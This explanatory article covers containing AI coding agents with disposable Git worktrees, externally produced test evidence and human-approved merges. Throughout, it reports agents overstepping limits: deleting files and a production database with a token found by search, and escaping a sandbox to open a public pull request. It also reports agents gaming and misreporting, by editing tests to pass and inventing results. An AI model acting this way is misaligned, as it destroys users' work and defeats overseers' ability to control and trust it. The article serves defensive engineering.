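# Disposable worktrees, authenticated evidence and human commits for AI coding agents

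## What does it mean to hold an AI agent's changes back until a human commits?

An AI coding agent is a language model that uses tools to edit files and run commands in a software repository. Products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have millions of users. Many of these agents run on the user's computer with the user's permissions, so a mistake can destroy anything the user could, including source code, the project's recorded history and sometimes the live service that the code runs.

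One engineering approach is to let the agent work freely in a copy that its user can throw away, and to keep its changes out of anything that matters until a person accepts them. A process that the agent cannot interfere with produces the evidence about those changes.

### The agent and its loop

A language model only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate program, the harness, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a request to read a file or run a command. The harness may ask the user for permission before it carries out the call. It then sends the result back to the model, which produces the next call. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before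 the task is finished or the user ends the session.

The harness itself implements the built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, so it can check each call against a rule about which paths are off limits. The shell tool can run any command, and the harness can check only the command's text, which often reveals little about what the command will do to the disk.

Suppose a company keeps its billing code in a repository and automatically deploys whatever reaches the main branch to its live billing service. Some invoice totals are off by a cent, so a developer asks an agent to fix the rounding error in `invoice.py`. The agent starts from the latest recorded version on the main branch, the base commit, B. The difference between B and the version the agent proposes is the candidate change, and it stays a candidate until someone accepts it.

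Even this small job involves reading files, editing them, running tests and perhaps installing a missing package. Most harnesses ask the user before risky steps. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Users who face hundreds of such requests in a session start approving everything, or turn the requests off. Holding the changes back moves the main decision to the end, when the user can look at what the agent changed instead of guessing what a command will change.

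Holding changes back for review only works for effects that someone can still reverse. If a program sends a secret key to a stranger, no later review can undo the leak. Harnesses therefore also use sandboxes, which restrict the files (and often the network) that a command can reach. A sandbox limits how far damage spreads but doesn't protect the files inside it. Prompt injection makes these limits more necessary. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, a project file or a bug report, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The bug report about the missing cent could contain such instructions.

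### From an edit to a running service

Git is the program that records the history of most software projects, including the billing code. A change passes through several stages between the agent's first edit and a customer's invoice, and at each stage it becomes harder to undo, or someone else has to undo it.

The **working tree** is the set of editable files, as distinct from the recorded history. When the agent saves a new version of `invoice.py`, it overwrites the old one, and Git records nothing. If the old file matched B, the developer loses nothing, because Git's *restore* command can bring it back from that commit. If the developer was halfway through editing it, those edits are gone. The introductory book on Git's website warns that work nobody committed "is likely never to be seen again". The same goes for untracked files, which were neither in the last snapshot nor marked for the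 next one.

**Index.** The command `git add` copies a file's current contents into the index, or staging area, which lists what the next commit will contain. Anyone working in that repository can then undo a mistaken change to the file in the working tree by restoring the copy in the index.

A **commit** is a snapshot of all the tracked files, stored with its parent or parents, an author, a committer, timestamps and a message. According to Git's data model documentation, every commit has an ID that is a cryptographic hash of its contents. Such a hash, or digest, is a short string computed from some bytes that changes when the bytes change. "B" therefore stands for a string that identifies the exact contents of every tracked file in the base version.

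A commit never changes after Git creates it. A branch is a movable name for the latest commit in a line of work. "Amending" a commit creates a new one and moves the branch name to it. The old commit stays recoverable through the reflog, a local log of where each branch has pointed, until the log entry expires. Git can then delete the commit.

The snapshots, branch names and reflog sit in an ordinary directory called `.git`, which an agent can delete or overwrite like any other, as Zhong and colleagues note. Committing therefore protects the developer much better against a bad edit than against a command that damages the history itself.

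**Pushing** sends commits to a remote repository, usually the shared copy on a service such as GitHub. It normally requires a credential, which is a key, password or token that the server checks before accepting the commits. According to Git's glossary, a push fails if the remote branch has commits that the sender's branch lacks, so an ordinary push can only add commits. A forced push overrides that check and can lose a colleague's work, as Git's manual page for the command notes.

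After a push, the developer can no longer undo the commits alone. They can move or delete the remote branch if the server permits it, but colleagues who have already fetched the commits keep their copies. The push also doesn't copy the developer's local reflog to the server. If one of the commits contained a password, the only real remedy is to change it.

**Merging** brings the contents of one branch into another. If main has not moved since B, Git can point main at the agent's latest commit, which is called a fast-forward. Otherwise it normally creates a new commit with both branches as parents. On shared projects, the merge usually goes through a pull request, a page where reviewers first read and discuss the changes. Main is often a protected branch, meaning the server refuses any change that fails the project's rules. Someone with the right to change main can still undo a merge with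 `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses the merged changes but keeps them in the history.

**Deployment.** Projects automate their releases with workflows, which are files in the repository that list the commands an automation service runs (Hossen, 2026, *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*). In the billing repository, a merge into main starts one. If the new rounding rule is wrong, whoever operates the service can restore the old version, perhaps within minutes, but cannot recall the invoices that the faulty version has already sent. A project can make its deployments wait for a designated reviewer's approval, but the billing repository does not, so the merge is the last point at which someone can refuse the change before deployment begins.

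Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) go further in *Guarded Commits* and treat merging into a protected branch as the irreversible act itself. This is too strong as a claim about Git, since a revert restores the files, but a revert cannot undo what the merge triggered, such as a deployment. Their description is therefore right for a repository that deploys on every merge, though the irreversible step comes later if a person releases by hand once a month.

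### Three ways for it to go wrong

The three parts of the pattern answer different failures, and the invoice can suffer all of them.

The first is damage during the work. For example, an agent cleaning up after a failed test might delete a directory where the developer kept uncommitted notes. The disposable copy is meant to prevent this by directing the agent's ordinary edits to files that nobody minds losing. It can be a worktree, which Git defines as an additional working tree attached to the same repository, or a fully separate copy, though the two differ a good deal in what they protect.

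A false or altered account of the work is a separate problem, and it can arise even when nothing has broken. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with an agent that has finished its change. The tests pass and a reviewer is reading a compact diff, but the available record may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters. Submitting work also appears to be weak evidence of having done it. Jarmak reports a comparison of four models on 50 tasks, 1,750 runs in all, in which one model submitted work in every trial but an external check found only 44% of its tasks solved.

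The agent's own statements can be misleading. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and immediately declared that no problems had occurred. In others, agents changed the tests to make them pass and left the fault in place. An agent working on `invoice.py` could change the total that a test expects and then truthfully report that all tests pass, even though the fault remains.

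The pattern therefore uses a separate process, rather than the agent, to produce the evidence. This process runs chosen tests on the exact candidate change and stores the result in an evidence record, linked by digest to the files it concerns. It authenticates the record with a code or signature made with a key that the agent does not hold.

Someone may also accept a bad change. The agent's new version may pass tests that nobody has tampered with and still round half a cent up where the company's contracts require something else. Tests can catch that only if someone thought to include the rounding rule, so the decision goes to a person who knows what an invoice should show.

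The human's decision must also control whether the merge happens. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that before agents, the person who approved a merge typically held the token used to carry it out. Now the agent's process may hold the token while the human reads the diff somewhere else, so the merge can go ahead whatever the human decides. They propose credential confinement, which keeps the merge token in a process that the agent does not control. That process merges only if a check, called the commit gate, finds a valid approval.

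Disposable worktrees, authenticated evidence and human commits can't replace one another. A disposable copy doesn't correct a wrong rounding rule, so the error is still there when someone merges the changes. Authenticated test results can't restore deleted files. A developer who approves changes based on the agent's own summary is still mostly trusting the agent.

### Which commit?

Writers on this subject use "commit" for at least three different acts, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge how much protection a system provides.

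Sometimes "commit" means an ordinary Git commit on a scratch branch. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes running each session in its own worktree on a new branch. By default, that branch starts from the remote repository's default branch, but a setting makes it start from the developer's current local commit, including unpushed work. The agent can commit there as often as is useful. If the user later chooses to remove the worktree, this deletes the directory, its branch and all the work in them. These commits save the agent's progress but don't establish whether the change is any good.

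*TLA-Verus* (2026), a system in which language-model agents write proofs, uses the same division. The proving agent commits to a branch called dev, and its commits enter main only after they pass mechanical checks and a reviewer accepts them. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026), even a push can be provisional. Each task gets its own gateway repository, and the code the agent pushes there stays quarantined while the user decides which commits or files to forward.

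Zhong and colleagues use "commit" to mean applying an agent's changes to the real files, not recording them in Git's history. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds back every change the agent makes to files, inside or outside the repository. Programs that the agent runs see the changed files, while the real ones stay as they were. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them or aborts, which discards them. The agent can do neither. If the developer commits the new `invoice.py` in this sense, the file in the working tree changes, but Git records nothing and customers still get the old rounding.

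Bindschaedler and colleagues use "commit" to mean the external act that local rollback cannot cleanly undo. In their coding example, this is the merge into the protected branch. They borrow the term from databases, but they mean a discipline for irreversible side effects and do not promise a database's full guarantees.

The "human commit" of the pattern is closest to this last sense: the decision to accept a change, regardless of who typed `git commit`. The agent may make twenty commits on its scratch branch while looking for the missing cent, and the last of them may become the tip of main unchanged after a fast-forward. The change still had a human commit if the developer looked at that version and decided to accept it.

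Conversely, an approval under a person's name may have no person behind it. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup where coding agents worked through people's accounts, counts 71 approvals for which nobody can now establish who decided. It adds that this does not show 71 missing human decisions, since the platform's records cannot rule out that people properly committed some or all of those changes.

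## What harm have coding agents done to files, repositories and live systems?

The broadest evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They collected the reports to make the case for their own filesystem, YoloFS, so they had a reason to look hard for faults in existing safeguards, which matters when reading their account of causes.

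### Who reported what

Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues (public bug reports), 31 from social media, 25 from product forums and 18 from blog posts. The other 11 came from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. Claude Code is the subject of 97 reports, Codex 61, Cursor 37, Gemini 32 and Copilot 28. The remaining 35 involve eight other products. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

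Zhong and colleagues class only 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, meaning confirmed harm. Another 49 are exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack, and 83 are weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated damage. Even the "confirmed" harm is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers worked from what people posted and not from the affected computers.

The researchers first read 100 of the reports themselves to work out the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, including the first 100 as a check against the human labels. The researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions as they went. The paper does not report how often the agent and the humans agreed. This hardly matters for telling a deletion from a leak, but small differences between the subtler categories deserve little weight.

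### What the agents did to the files

The figures on impact cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each one leaves out reports that lack the relevant detail.

Overwriting accounted for 44% of the reports, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for the remaining 17%. In one case, an agent replaced a project's whole `.env` file, which usually holds passwords and keys, with a single variable. In another, an agent copied the empty placeholders that iCloud had left on a disk and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents.

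In 42% of reports, the harm extended outside the project, to system files (15%), the user's own files (14%) or secrets (13%). Banning all access outside the project would be a poor solution because ordinary work requires some of it. For example, package managers write to directories that several projects share.

In reports that record what the agent did next, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the damage and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, such as invented test results or made-up recovery steps. Most users (83%) noticed the damage at once, while 10% found out later and 8% never did. The cases that users never noticed come from security researchers, who were mostly demonstrating silent theft of credentials. The 83% is surely too high for agent use in general, because people who never notice a loss don't report it.

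Among the reports with a known outcome, 40% describe permanent loss (23% total, 17% partial). In another 31%, the damage was easy to undo, often with one Git command. The remaining 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring from backups.

### What went wrong

The study assigns causes to the model, the harness and the user across all 290 reports, and one report can have several causes.

| Cause | Reports | Typical case |
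|---|---|---|
| Model, in total | 168 | |
| Wrong action | 130 | The agent deletes files that the user asked it to archive |
| Instructions not followed | 56 | The agent runs a command that the project's rules forbid |
| Prompt injection | 21 | The agent follows text that an attacker hid in a web page |
| Harness, in total | 218 | |
| Guardrail failure | 147 | A restriction misses a harmful command or blocks a harmless one |
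| Rigid policy | 130 | Fixed rules are too loose or too strict for the task |
| User, in total | 105 | |
| Automatic approval | 80 | The user has turned approval requests off |
| Uninformative request | 31 | The request shows a command but not its effect |

Some of the mistakes were almost trivial. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the home directory instead. Other agents understood the task but went beyond it. One was asked to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

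The harness total includes all 83 weaknesses as well as the incidents and exploits, so it is not a count of the times a harness let damage through. Some of the weaknesses are complaints that a product asks for approval too often or that a sandbox blocks the graphics processor, and several are feature requests. Zhong and colleagues reasonably argue that such annoyances, though not damage themselves, push users to switch protection off. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

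### Why nobody can get a rate from this

Public reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because they don't give the number of sessions in which an agent could have done damage. The list of 158 incidents in 26 months is plainly incomplete. If it were complete, that would be very few incidents for products with millions of users.

One case it omits is a Cursor forum post titled *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*. A user asked for the right syntax to fix a colleague's Git problem. The agent gave the command, then ran a destructive one that erased hours of the user's own work.

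The reports are a skewed sample. People post about large or strange losses and rarely about a file they quickly restored, which raises the share of permanent losses. Leaks that nobody notices go unreported, which lowers it. The counts also depend on where people complain. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini have busy public issue trackers, whereas about half of the Cursor reports come from its own forum and only two from GitHub. The totals of 97 reports for Claude Code and 37 for Cursor therefore don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous.

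Individual events can also count more than once. Three entries concern one release of the Cline agent that deleted recently edited files. Two others describe Google's Antigravity agent wiping a D: drive with the same command, and appear to be one event that the duplicate check missed. The study is good evidence that these failures happen in ordinary use of many products, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of one in a given session.

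### How a day's work disappears from Git

Several of the reported losses involve Git commands, usually ones that discard uncommitted work. `git reset --hard` moves the current branch to a chosen commit and makes the tracked files in the working tree and index match it. Developers can use the reflog to recover commits, but not edits they had only saved to disk. In one report, Claude Code ran `git reset --hard` in the developer's main working directory while several instances were working, and destroyed two days of uncommitted infrastructure code.

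A **stash** is meant to guard against this. `git stash` stores uncommitted changes and returns the files to their last committed state, and `git stash drop` discards what it stored. In another case from the study, Claude Code dropped a stash containing three days of work, although the project's instruction file explicitly prohibited the command. The agent wrote that it would "get focused on solving the problem" and skip checking the rules. This explanation is generated text like the rest of its output, so it may not be the real reason.

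Git keeps a dropped stash for a while as an object that nothing points to, so a search soon afterwards can sometimes find the stashed work that the report calls permanently deleted. In the Cursor forum post *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, James_Prejsnar described lost work. The reply recommended looking for such objects, but warned that `git clean` permanently deletes untracked files.

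Agents can also do harm without breaking a rule. Codex once used `git restore` to discard a user's unrelated, unfinished edits so that its pull request would be "clean", which is a sensible aim in itself.

Written rules failed in these cases because nothing enforces them. The harness adds the instruction file to the model's input, but the model may not act on it. Zhong and colleagues count 38 reports in which the model ignored an instruction. In 28, the instruction was no longer in the model's input. When a long session fills the space available for input, the harness compacts the earlier conversation and can drop a rule. Even a better model couldn't follow a rule missing from its input.

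In the forum thread *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, Cursor confirms that the agent removed uncommitted changes and calls this a known issue. It suggests a written rule against destructive Git commands but adds, "It's not a guarantee", and tells users to commit or stash their changes first. Committing is the better choice, given what happened to the three-day stash.

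An agent can also destroy commits by deleting the directory that holds them. Another agent in the study ran a delete command from the top of the repository instead of from the build folder, destroying `.git` and more than 76 commits that the developer had not pushed.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The best-known case of harm to a live system happened in late April 2026, too late for the study to include. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds.

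The agent was doing a routine task in staging, where a company tests changes before they reach customers, when it found that its credentials did not match what it was trying to reach. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it then searched local files for another way in and found a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production storage.

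The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, which is a virtual disk. Railway's interface carried out the request without requiring confirmation. This deleted the production database and also its backups, because Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* faults PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of only in a test environment. The agent was working on a task in staging but could reach systems outside it. Crane blames both the agent and Railway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*.

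Almost all of this sequence comes from Crane, who relied partly on the agent's own account. He asked it to explain itself, and it produced what he calls a written confession, listing the safety rules it had violated and admitting that it had guessed. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises taking such details "with a grain of salt". That caution is justified because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The deletion itself is better supported, since Particle.news reports that Railway announced a recovery and a patch that delays deletions.

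Reports differ on the final loss. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 27 April, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The Verge and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* both report that the data was eventually recovered. The OECD summary most likely predates the recovery or overlooks it. The evidence best supports a long outage followed by a restoration, though full recovery is unconfirmed.

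Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a case similar to PocketOS. Alexey Grigorev lost two and a half years of website records, including the recovery snapshots, while moving a site to Amazon's cloud. That story also has "a happy ending of sorts", but in both cases the agent could destroy the backups along with the data.

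### A result that OpenAI could not take back

An agent can also do harm by publishing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the workplace chat service Slack. The contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and opened pull request 287 on the public repository.

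The contest's instructions were genuine and harmless but happened to conflict with OpenAI's, so this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense. Earlier models had faced the same obstacle and given up.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. The post lists six later record entries that cite it. The pull request and the later entries are public, but OpenAI is the only source for what it had told the model.

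OpenAI paused access to the model and restored it after adding a monitor that watches entire sessions. In replays of earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. The company judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. These included the model connecting to other running machines under its owner's name without a good reason.

### What a separate copy would have changed

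Suppose each of these agents had worked in a complete second copy of the project, with its own files and Git history, but with the same user permissions and network access.

| Harm | Would the copy have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Overwritten project files and discarded uncommitted work | Yes, if the agent's commands ran in the copy |
| The dropped stash and the deleted `.git` directory | Yes, because the copy has its own |
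| Deleted home directories and system files | No, the agent can still reach them |
| Leaked keys and passwords | No, a leak only requires reading |
| Deleted databases at PocketOS and on Grigorev's site | No, the databases were not in the project's files |
| OpenAI's public pull request | No, the model sent it over the network |
| Weakened tests and invented results | No, they reach the user along with the change |

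The condition in the first row matters because a spare copy doesn't help if the agent runs its reset somewhere else. The two-day loss happened in the developer's main working directory while several instances were running. The second row assumes a fully separate copy because a Git worktree shares its stash with the repository it is attached to, so using one would have left the three-day stash just as exposed.

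If 42% of the study's reports with a known scope involve harm outside the project, a copy of the project could have prevented the harm in at most roughly 58% of them. The true share is lower, because some agents leaked secrets from files inside the project, which a copy would not have stopped. These figures are also skewed because they cover only the harm that people reported.

A disposable worktree does not protect remote machines, even from ordinary Git commands. In *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*, an agent logged in to a running machine to clear the way for a push. It stashed all uncommitted changes there, including untracked files, which removed credential files. The push then succeeded. Git would still have held the files in the stash, but the live system needed them on disk.

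At PocketOS, a copy containing only the project's tracked files might have left out the file with the token, but the agent could still have searched the rest of the developer's disk. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion. The delay that Railway added afterwards might also have prevented it, if someone had noticed in time.

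## What does a Git worktree separate, and what does it still share?

A worktree has its own files but, unlike the complete second copy imagined above, shares the Git history of the repository it came from. This makes it quick to create, but it also means the agent can still access part of the developer's work.

### One repository, several sets of files

An ordinary repository has one worktree, the directory where the developer edits files, which Git's manual calls the main worktree. The command `git worktree add` creates another directory, called a linked worktree, and fills it with the tracked files of a chosen commit. The feature isn't specific to agents. In the manual's example, a developer is in the middle of a messy refactoring when their boss demands an urgent fix. They make the fix in a temporary worktree, commit it, remove the worktree and return to the refactoring.

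The main worktree contains the real `.git` directory. A linked worktree instead has a small text file called `.git`, which contains the path to a private subdirectory of the real one. If the main repository is in `billing`, a worktree called `billing-agent` gets the subdirectory `billing/.git/worktrees/billing-agent`. This subdirectory holds the few things that must differ between worktrees, mainly the index and HEAD, which records the branch or commit that the worktree is on. Git uses the main `.git` directory for nearly everything else.

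A `git add` in one worktree therefore stages nothing in another. `git reset --hard`, the command behind the two-day loss described earlier, affects only the tracked files in the worktree where it runs and the branch checked out there. By default, Git doesn't allow two worktrees to be on the same branch, so that branch is normally one only the agent uses.

The shared part is larger. It includes the object store, which holds every commit and every recorded version of every file, and the branches and tags, which Git stores as names under `refs/`. Worktrees share all names under `refs/` except three specialised groups. The stash is shared too, because Git stores the latest one under `refs/stash` and finds older ones through that name's log, so a worktree would not have protected the three-day stash.

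According to Git's repository layout documentation, linked worktrees use the main repository's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as just before a commit. The worktrees also use the main repository's configuration file, though a project can turn on an extension that adds separate settings for each worktree.

A full clone, made with `git clone`, is a repository in its own right.

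| | Linked worktree | Full clone |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked files | Separate | Separate |
| HEAD and index | Separate | Separate |
| Commits and stored file versions | Shared | Normally separate |
| Branches and tags | Shared | Separate |
| Stash | Shared | Separate, empty at first |
| Hooks | Shared | Separate |
| Configuration | Shared by default | Separate |
| The developer's uncommitted edits | Not included | Not included |
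| Access to the rest of the disk | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A clone normally has its own objects, but it can borrow them from another repository through a mechanism called alternates. Such a clone breaks if someone deletes the objects it borrows.

Sharing is convenient because the developer can inspect an agent's commit from the main worktree as soon as it is made, without having to fetch it as they would from a clone. A clone gives better protection against the agent dropping a stash or deleting a branch. Neither a linked worktree nor a clone stops an agent from accessing the original directory by its path, so some systems put the clone in a container and pass its commits through a gateway.

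Git's manual also describes worktree support for submodules (repositories nested inside another repository) as incomplete, and advises against checking out several copies of a project that contains them. It still labels multiple checkouts in general "experimental".

### The rounding fix, from creation to deletion

In the invoice example, the developer is in the `billing` directory and wants the agent to start from commit B. A real command would use the commit's ID instead of `B`.

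```
git worktree add -b agent/rounding ../billing-agent B
```

This creates the branch `agent/rounding` at B and puts B's tracked files in a new directory next to the old one. Without the final argument, Git would start the branch from the developer's current commit, which might not be B. The developer then starts the agent in `billing-agent`, where it edits `invoice.py`, adds a test and perhaps makes a few commits.

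When the agent stops, the developer collects the result.

```
cd ../billing-agent
git add -A
git commit -m "Candidate rounding fix"
git rev-parse HEAD
git diff --binary B HEAD > ../rounding.patch
```

`git add -A` picks up new files as well as changed ones. A plain `git diff` would leave out the new test if the agent had never added it to Git. If the agent has already committed everything, the commit command reports that there is nothing to commit. The next line prints the ID of the final commit, C. The last line saves the whole difference between B and C to a file.

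The comparison should use B, not `main`. If a colleague merged a change while the agent was working, comparing C with the new `main` would make it look as though the agent had undone that change.

After the developer has accepted or rejected the candidate change, the worktree can go.

```
cd ../billing
git worktree remove ../billing-agent
git branch -D agent/rounding
```

Git won't remove a worktree that has modified or untracked files unless the user adds `--force`. This check doesn't cover ignored files, so Git deletes a test log in an ignored directory without warning. Once the developer has committed the candidate change, the worktree counts as clean and Git will remove it without `--force`.

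At that point the branch protects C from Git's clean-up, which keeps objects that it can reach from a branch, a tag or another name under `refs/`. The last command deletes the branch even if `main` doesn't contain its commits. Git also deletes the worktree's log with the worktree and the branch's log with the branch, so the logs that would normally help someone find C are gone too. If nobody merged C, Git will eventually delete it.

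So before running those commands, the developer should save anything they may need later, starting with the patch and the IDs of B and C. Without its base, a patch doesn't show the program it changed. Tagging C or copying it to another repository keeps the full version retrievable.

The developer should save the exact test commands, their complete output and exit codes, and any reports that the tests wrote to ignored directories, rather than just a line reporting that everything passed. Packages are often installed inside the worktree, and a later run with newer versions may give a different result, so the developer should record their versions as well. If the harness keeps its session log in the worktree, the developer should save that too, but leave out files such as `.env` that contain passwords.

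All this has to be stored outside both the worktree and the shared `.git` directory, because the agent can normally write to both. A rejected change is worth keeping the same way if someone may later ask why it was rejected.

### How Claude Code manages its worktrees

Anthropic's Claude Code automates much of this. The command `claude --worktree rounding` creates a worktree in `.claude/worktrees/rounding/` inside the repository, on a new branch called `worktree-rounding`, and starts a session there.

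By default, the session starts from the remote repository's main line, but not necessarily from its newest commit. Claude Code fetches the latest version only if nobody has fetched in the past 24 hours. If the fetch takes longer than five seconds, it uses the copy it already has. The base can therefore be most of a day out of date even when nothing fails, so anyone who will need B's ID should record it at the start.

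A new worktree contains only tracked files. The billing program probably also needs a `.env` file, which Git ignores, containing its database address and password. The user can list such files in `.worktreeinclude`, and Claude Code copies them into every worktree it creates with Git. The user or the agent still has to install the project's packages in each one.

When the user ends an interactive session, Claude Code checks for changed or untracked files, unfinished work in submodules and new commits. If it finds none and the session is unnamed, it deletes the worktree and branch automatically. It asks first if the session has a name, if there is work to lose or if it can't tell. In non-interactive runs, Claude Code can't prompt the user, so the worktrees stay on disk until someone removes them.

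Claude Code can also give worktrees to subagents, which are agents that a session starts for parts of a task. Two subagents can then edit `invoice.py` at the same time without overwriting each other's changes. If a subagent finishes without changing anything, Claude Code removes its worktree. Otherwise, a periodic sweep deletes the worktree once it has passed a set age and contains no changed files, untracked files or unpushed commits. A lock prevents removal while the subagent is running.

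Subagents also start from the remote's main branch, so a subagent that needs to continue the session's unpushed work won't have it unless the user changes the base setting.

Plain Git doesn't stop an agent in one worktree from editing files in another, but Claude Code adds some checks. During a worktree session, it stops its editing tools from changing files in the main checkout and blocks shell commands that run from there. It also blocks Git commands that target the main checkout and commands whose text leaves it unclear where Git would act. It rejects a supposed worktree whose Git metadata leads back to the main checkout, because running `git reset --hard` there would reset the developer's own files.

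These checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so a command that doesn't involve Git can still overwrite files in the main checkout. Anthropic leaves such commands to the user's permission and sandbox settings.

If the worktree no longer exists when the user resumes a session, Claude Code prints a notice and continues in the directory where the user launched it, which may well be the main checkout. Approvals can also outlast the worktree, because when the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code usually saves that rule for the main checkout and all the repository's other worktrees. A user might approve a destructive command because the worktree's files are disposable, and that approval would then also apply where the user has files to keep.

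Codex and Cursor can also run agents in worktrees, but the checks and clean-up rules above are specific to Claude Code. Users of other products can't assume an exit prompt will protect their work.

### When the developer has unfinished edits

A worktree made from a commit leaves out uncommitted changes. If a developer is halfway through adding discounts to `invoice.py` when they ask the agent to fix the rounding, the agent will see the file without the discounts. Claude Code's option to start from the local commit doesn't help, because it includes unpushed commits but not uncommitted edits.

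*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source coding assistant that creates a branch and a worktree for each task. It copies the developer's uncommitted changes into the worktree and commits them there as a baseline, leaving the developer's own files and index unchanged. The agent works on top of this baseline, so it starts from the developer's current code.

When the time comes to merge, Sorcar has to leave the half-finished discounts behind. It uses Git's cherry-pick command, which takes the change that a commit made relative to its parent and applies it somewhere else. If S is the baseline and A is the agent's final version, the agent's own change is A − S. Sorcar replays that change without the developer's snapshot, so if the developer's branch is still at B, the result is

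B + (A − S).

This keeps the developer's work separate from the agent's, but it creates a smaller problem with the evidence. The agent ran its tests on A, which includes the developer's unfinished discount code, but the merged version doesn't include it. If the rounding fix calls a function that exists only in that code, it will pass in the worktree and fail after the merge. The tests need to run again on the replayed version.

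The merge also briefly affects the developer's real files. Sorcar stashes their edits, merges and then restores the edits. A lock on the repository prevents two Sorcar tasks from interleaving these steps. The lock presumably can't stop another program from using the same stash, but the baseline commit would still hold the edits as they stood when the task began.

Sorcar runs the agent on the user's files, with no worktree, if the directory isn't in a Git repository, the repository has no commits, or HEAD points directly to a commit instead of a branch. Sen's reason is that the assistant should never fail because of the state of Git. The fallback is convenient, but a user relying on the separate copy would be better off with an error. Claude Code stops with an error if someone asks for a worktree outside a Git repository and hasn't set up another way to create it.

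Sen reports that Sorcar completed 62.2% of the tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests how well agents work on the command line. This is evidence that the assistant is useful, but it isn't evidence that its isolation works.

### What stays within the agent's reach

A worktree doesn't change the agent's permissions, so it would not have protected the home directories, keys and remote systems in the earlier cases. Filesystems designed for agents, such as YoloFS, can protect more of the disk.

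Less obviously, an agent can also affect the developer through the shared Git directory. If the agent changes a hook while working in its own worktree, the new script can run the next time the developer commits in the main worktree. Configuration can have a similar effect because it can name filter drivers, which are commands that Git runs to convert files as it checks them out. Anthropic changed Claude Code to skip the repository's own filter drivers when it creates a worktree, because anything able to write to the repository, including Claude, could have added one. As a result, some projects' large files appear as small placeholders until someone downloads them.

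Worktrees also don't separate running programs. Suppose the developer has a test version of the billing service running on port 8000, the number that other programs use to connect to it. The agent tries to start its own version on the same port and fails because the port is taken. Its tests then connect to the developer's version, so they may pass without ever running the agent's version of the service.

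Two worktrees also share data if their copies of `.env` contain the same database address. If the agent renames a column to suit its new code, the developer's version of the program breaks, and deleting the agent's worktree doesn't restore the old name. Each worktree needs its own port and test database, which the project has to set up separately.

The copied `.env` is itself a risk. An agent often needs some password to run the tests, but it doesn't need the production one. Copying the developer's whole file into every worktree puts any token it contains in the agent's working directory, whereas the agent at PocketOS had to search for one.

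### The test copy that led back to the live files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of their live files in 103 seconds while rebuilding a test environment. The developer is the only source for this account and later deleted the post, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion "allegedly" happened.

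The developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was supposed to copy the relevant files, test its repairs on the copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The last involved replacing an old test copy, which the developer called a "mirror".

That mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to other folders. These led to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the agent wrote its own Python script to delete the old mirror. The script guarded against symbolic links, another kind of link, but not against junctions, so it followed them and deleted live files.

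The script removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. It also deleted the parts of `.git` that held the stored files, the branches and the logs. The index survived, so Git could still list 7,221 file paths, but it could no longer recover their contents. The agent noticed and told Craig that it had broken something.

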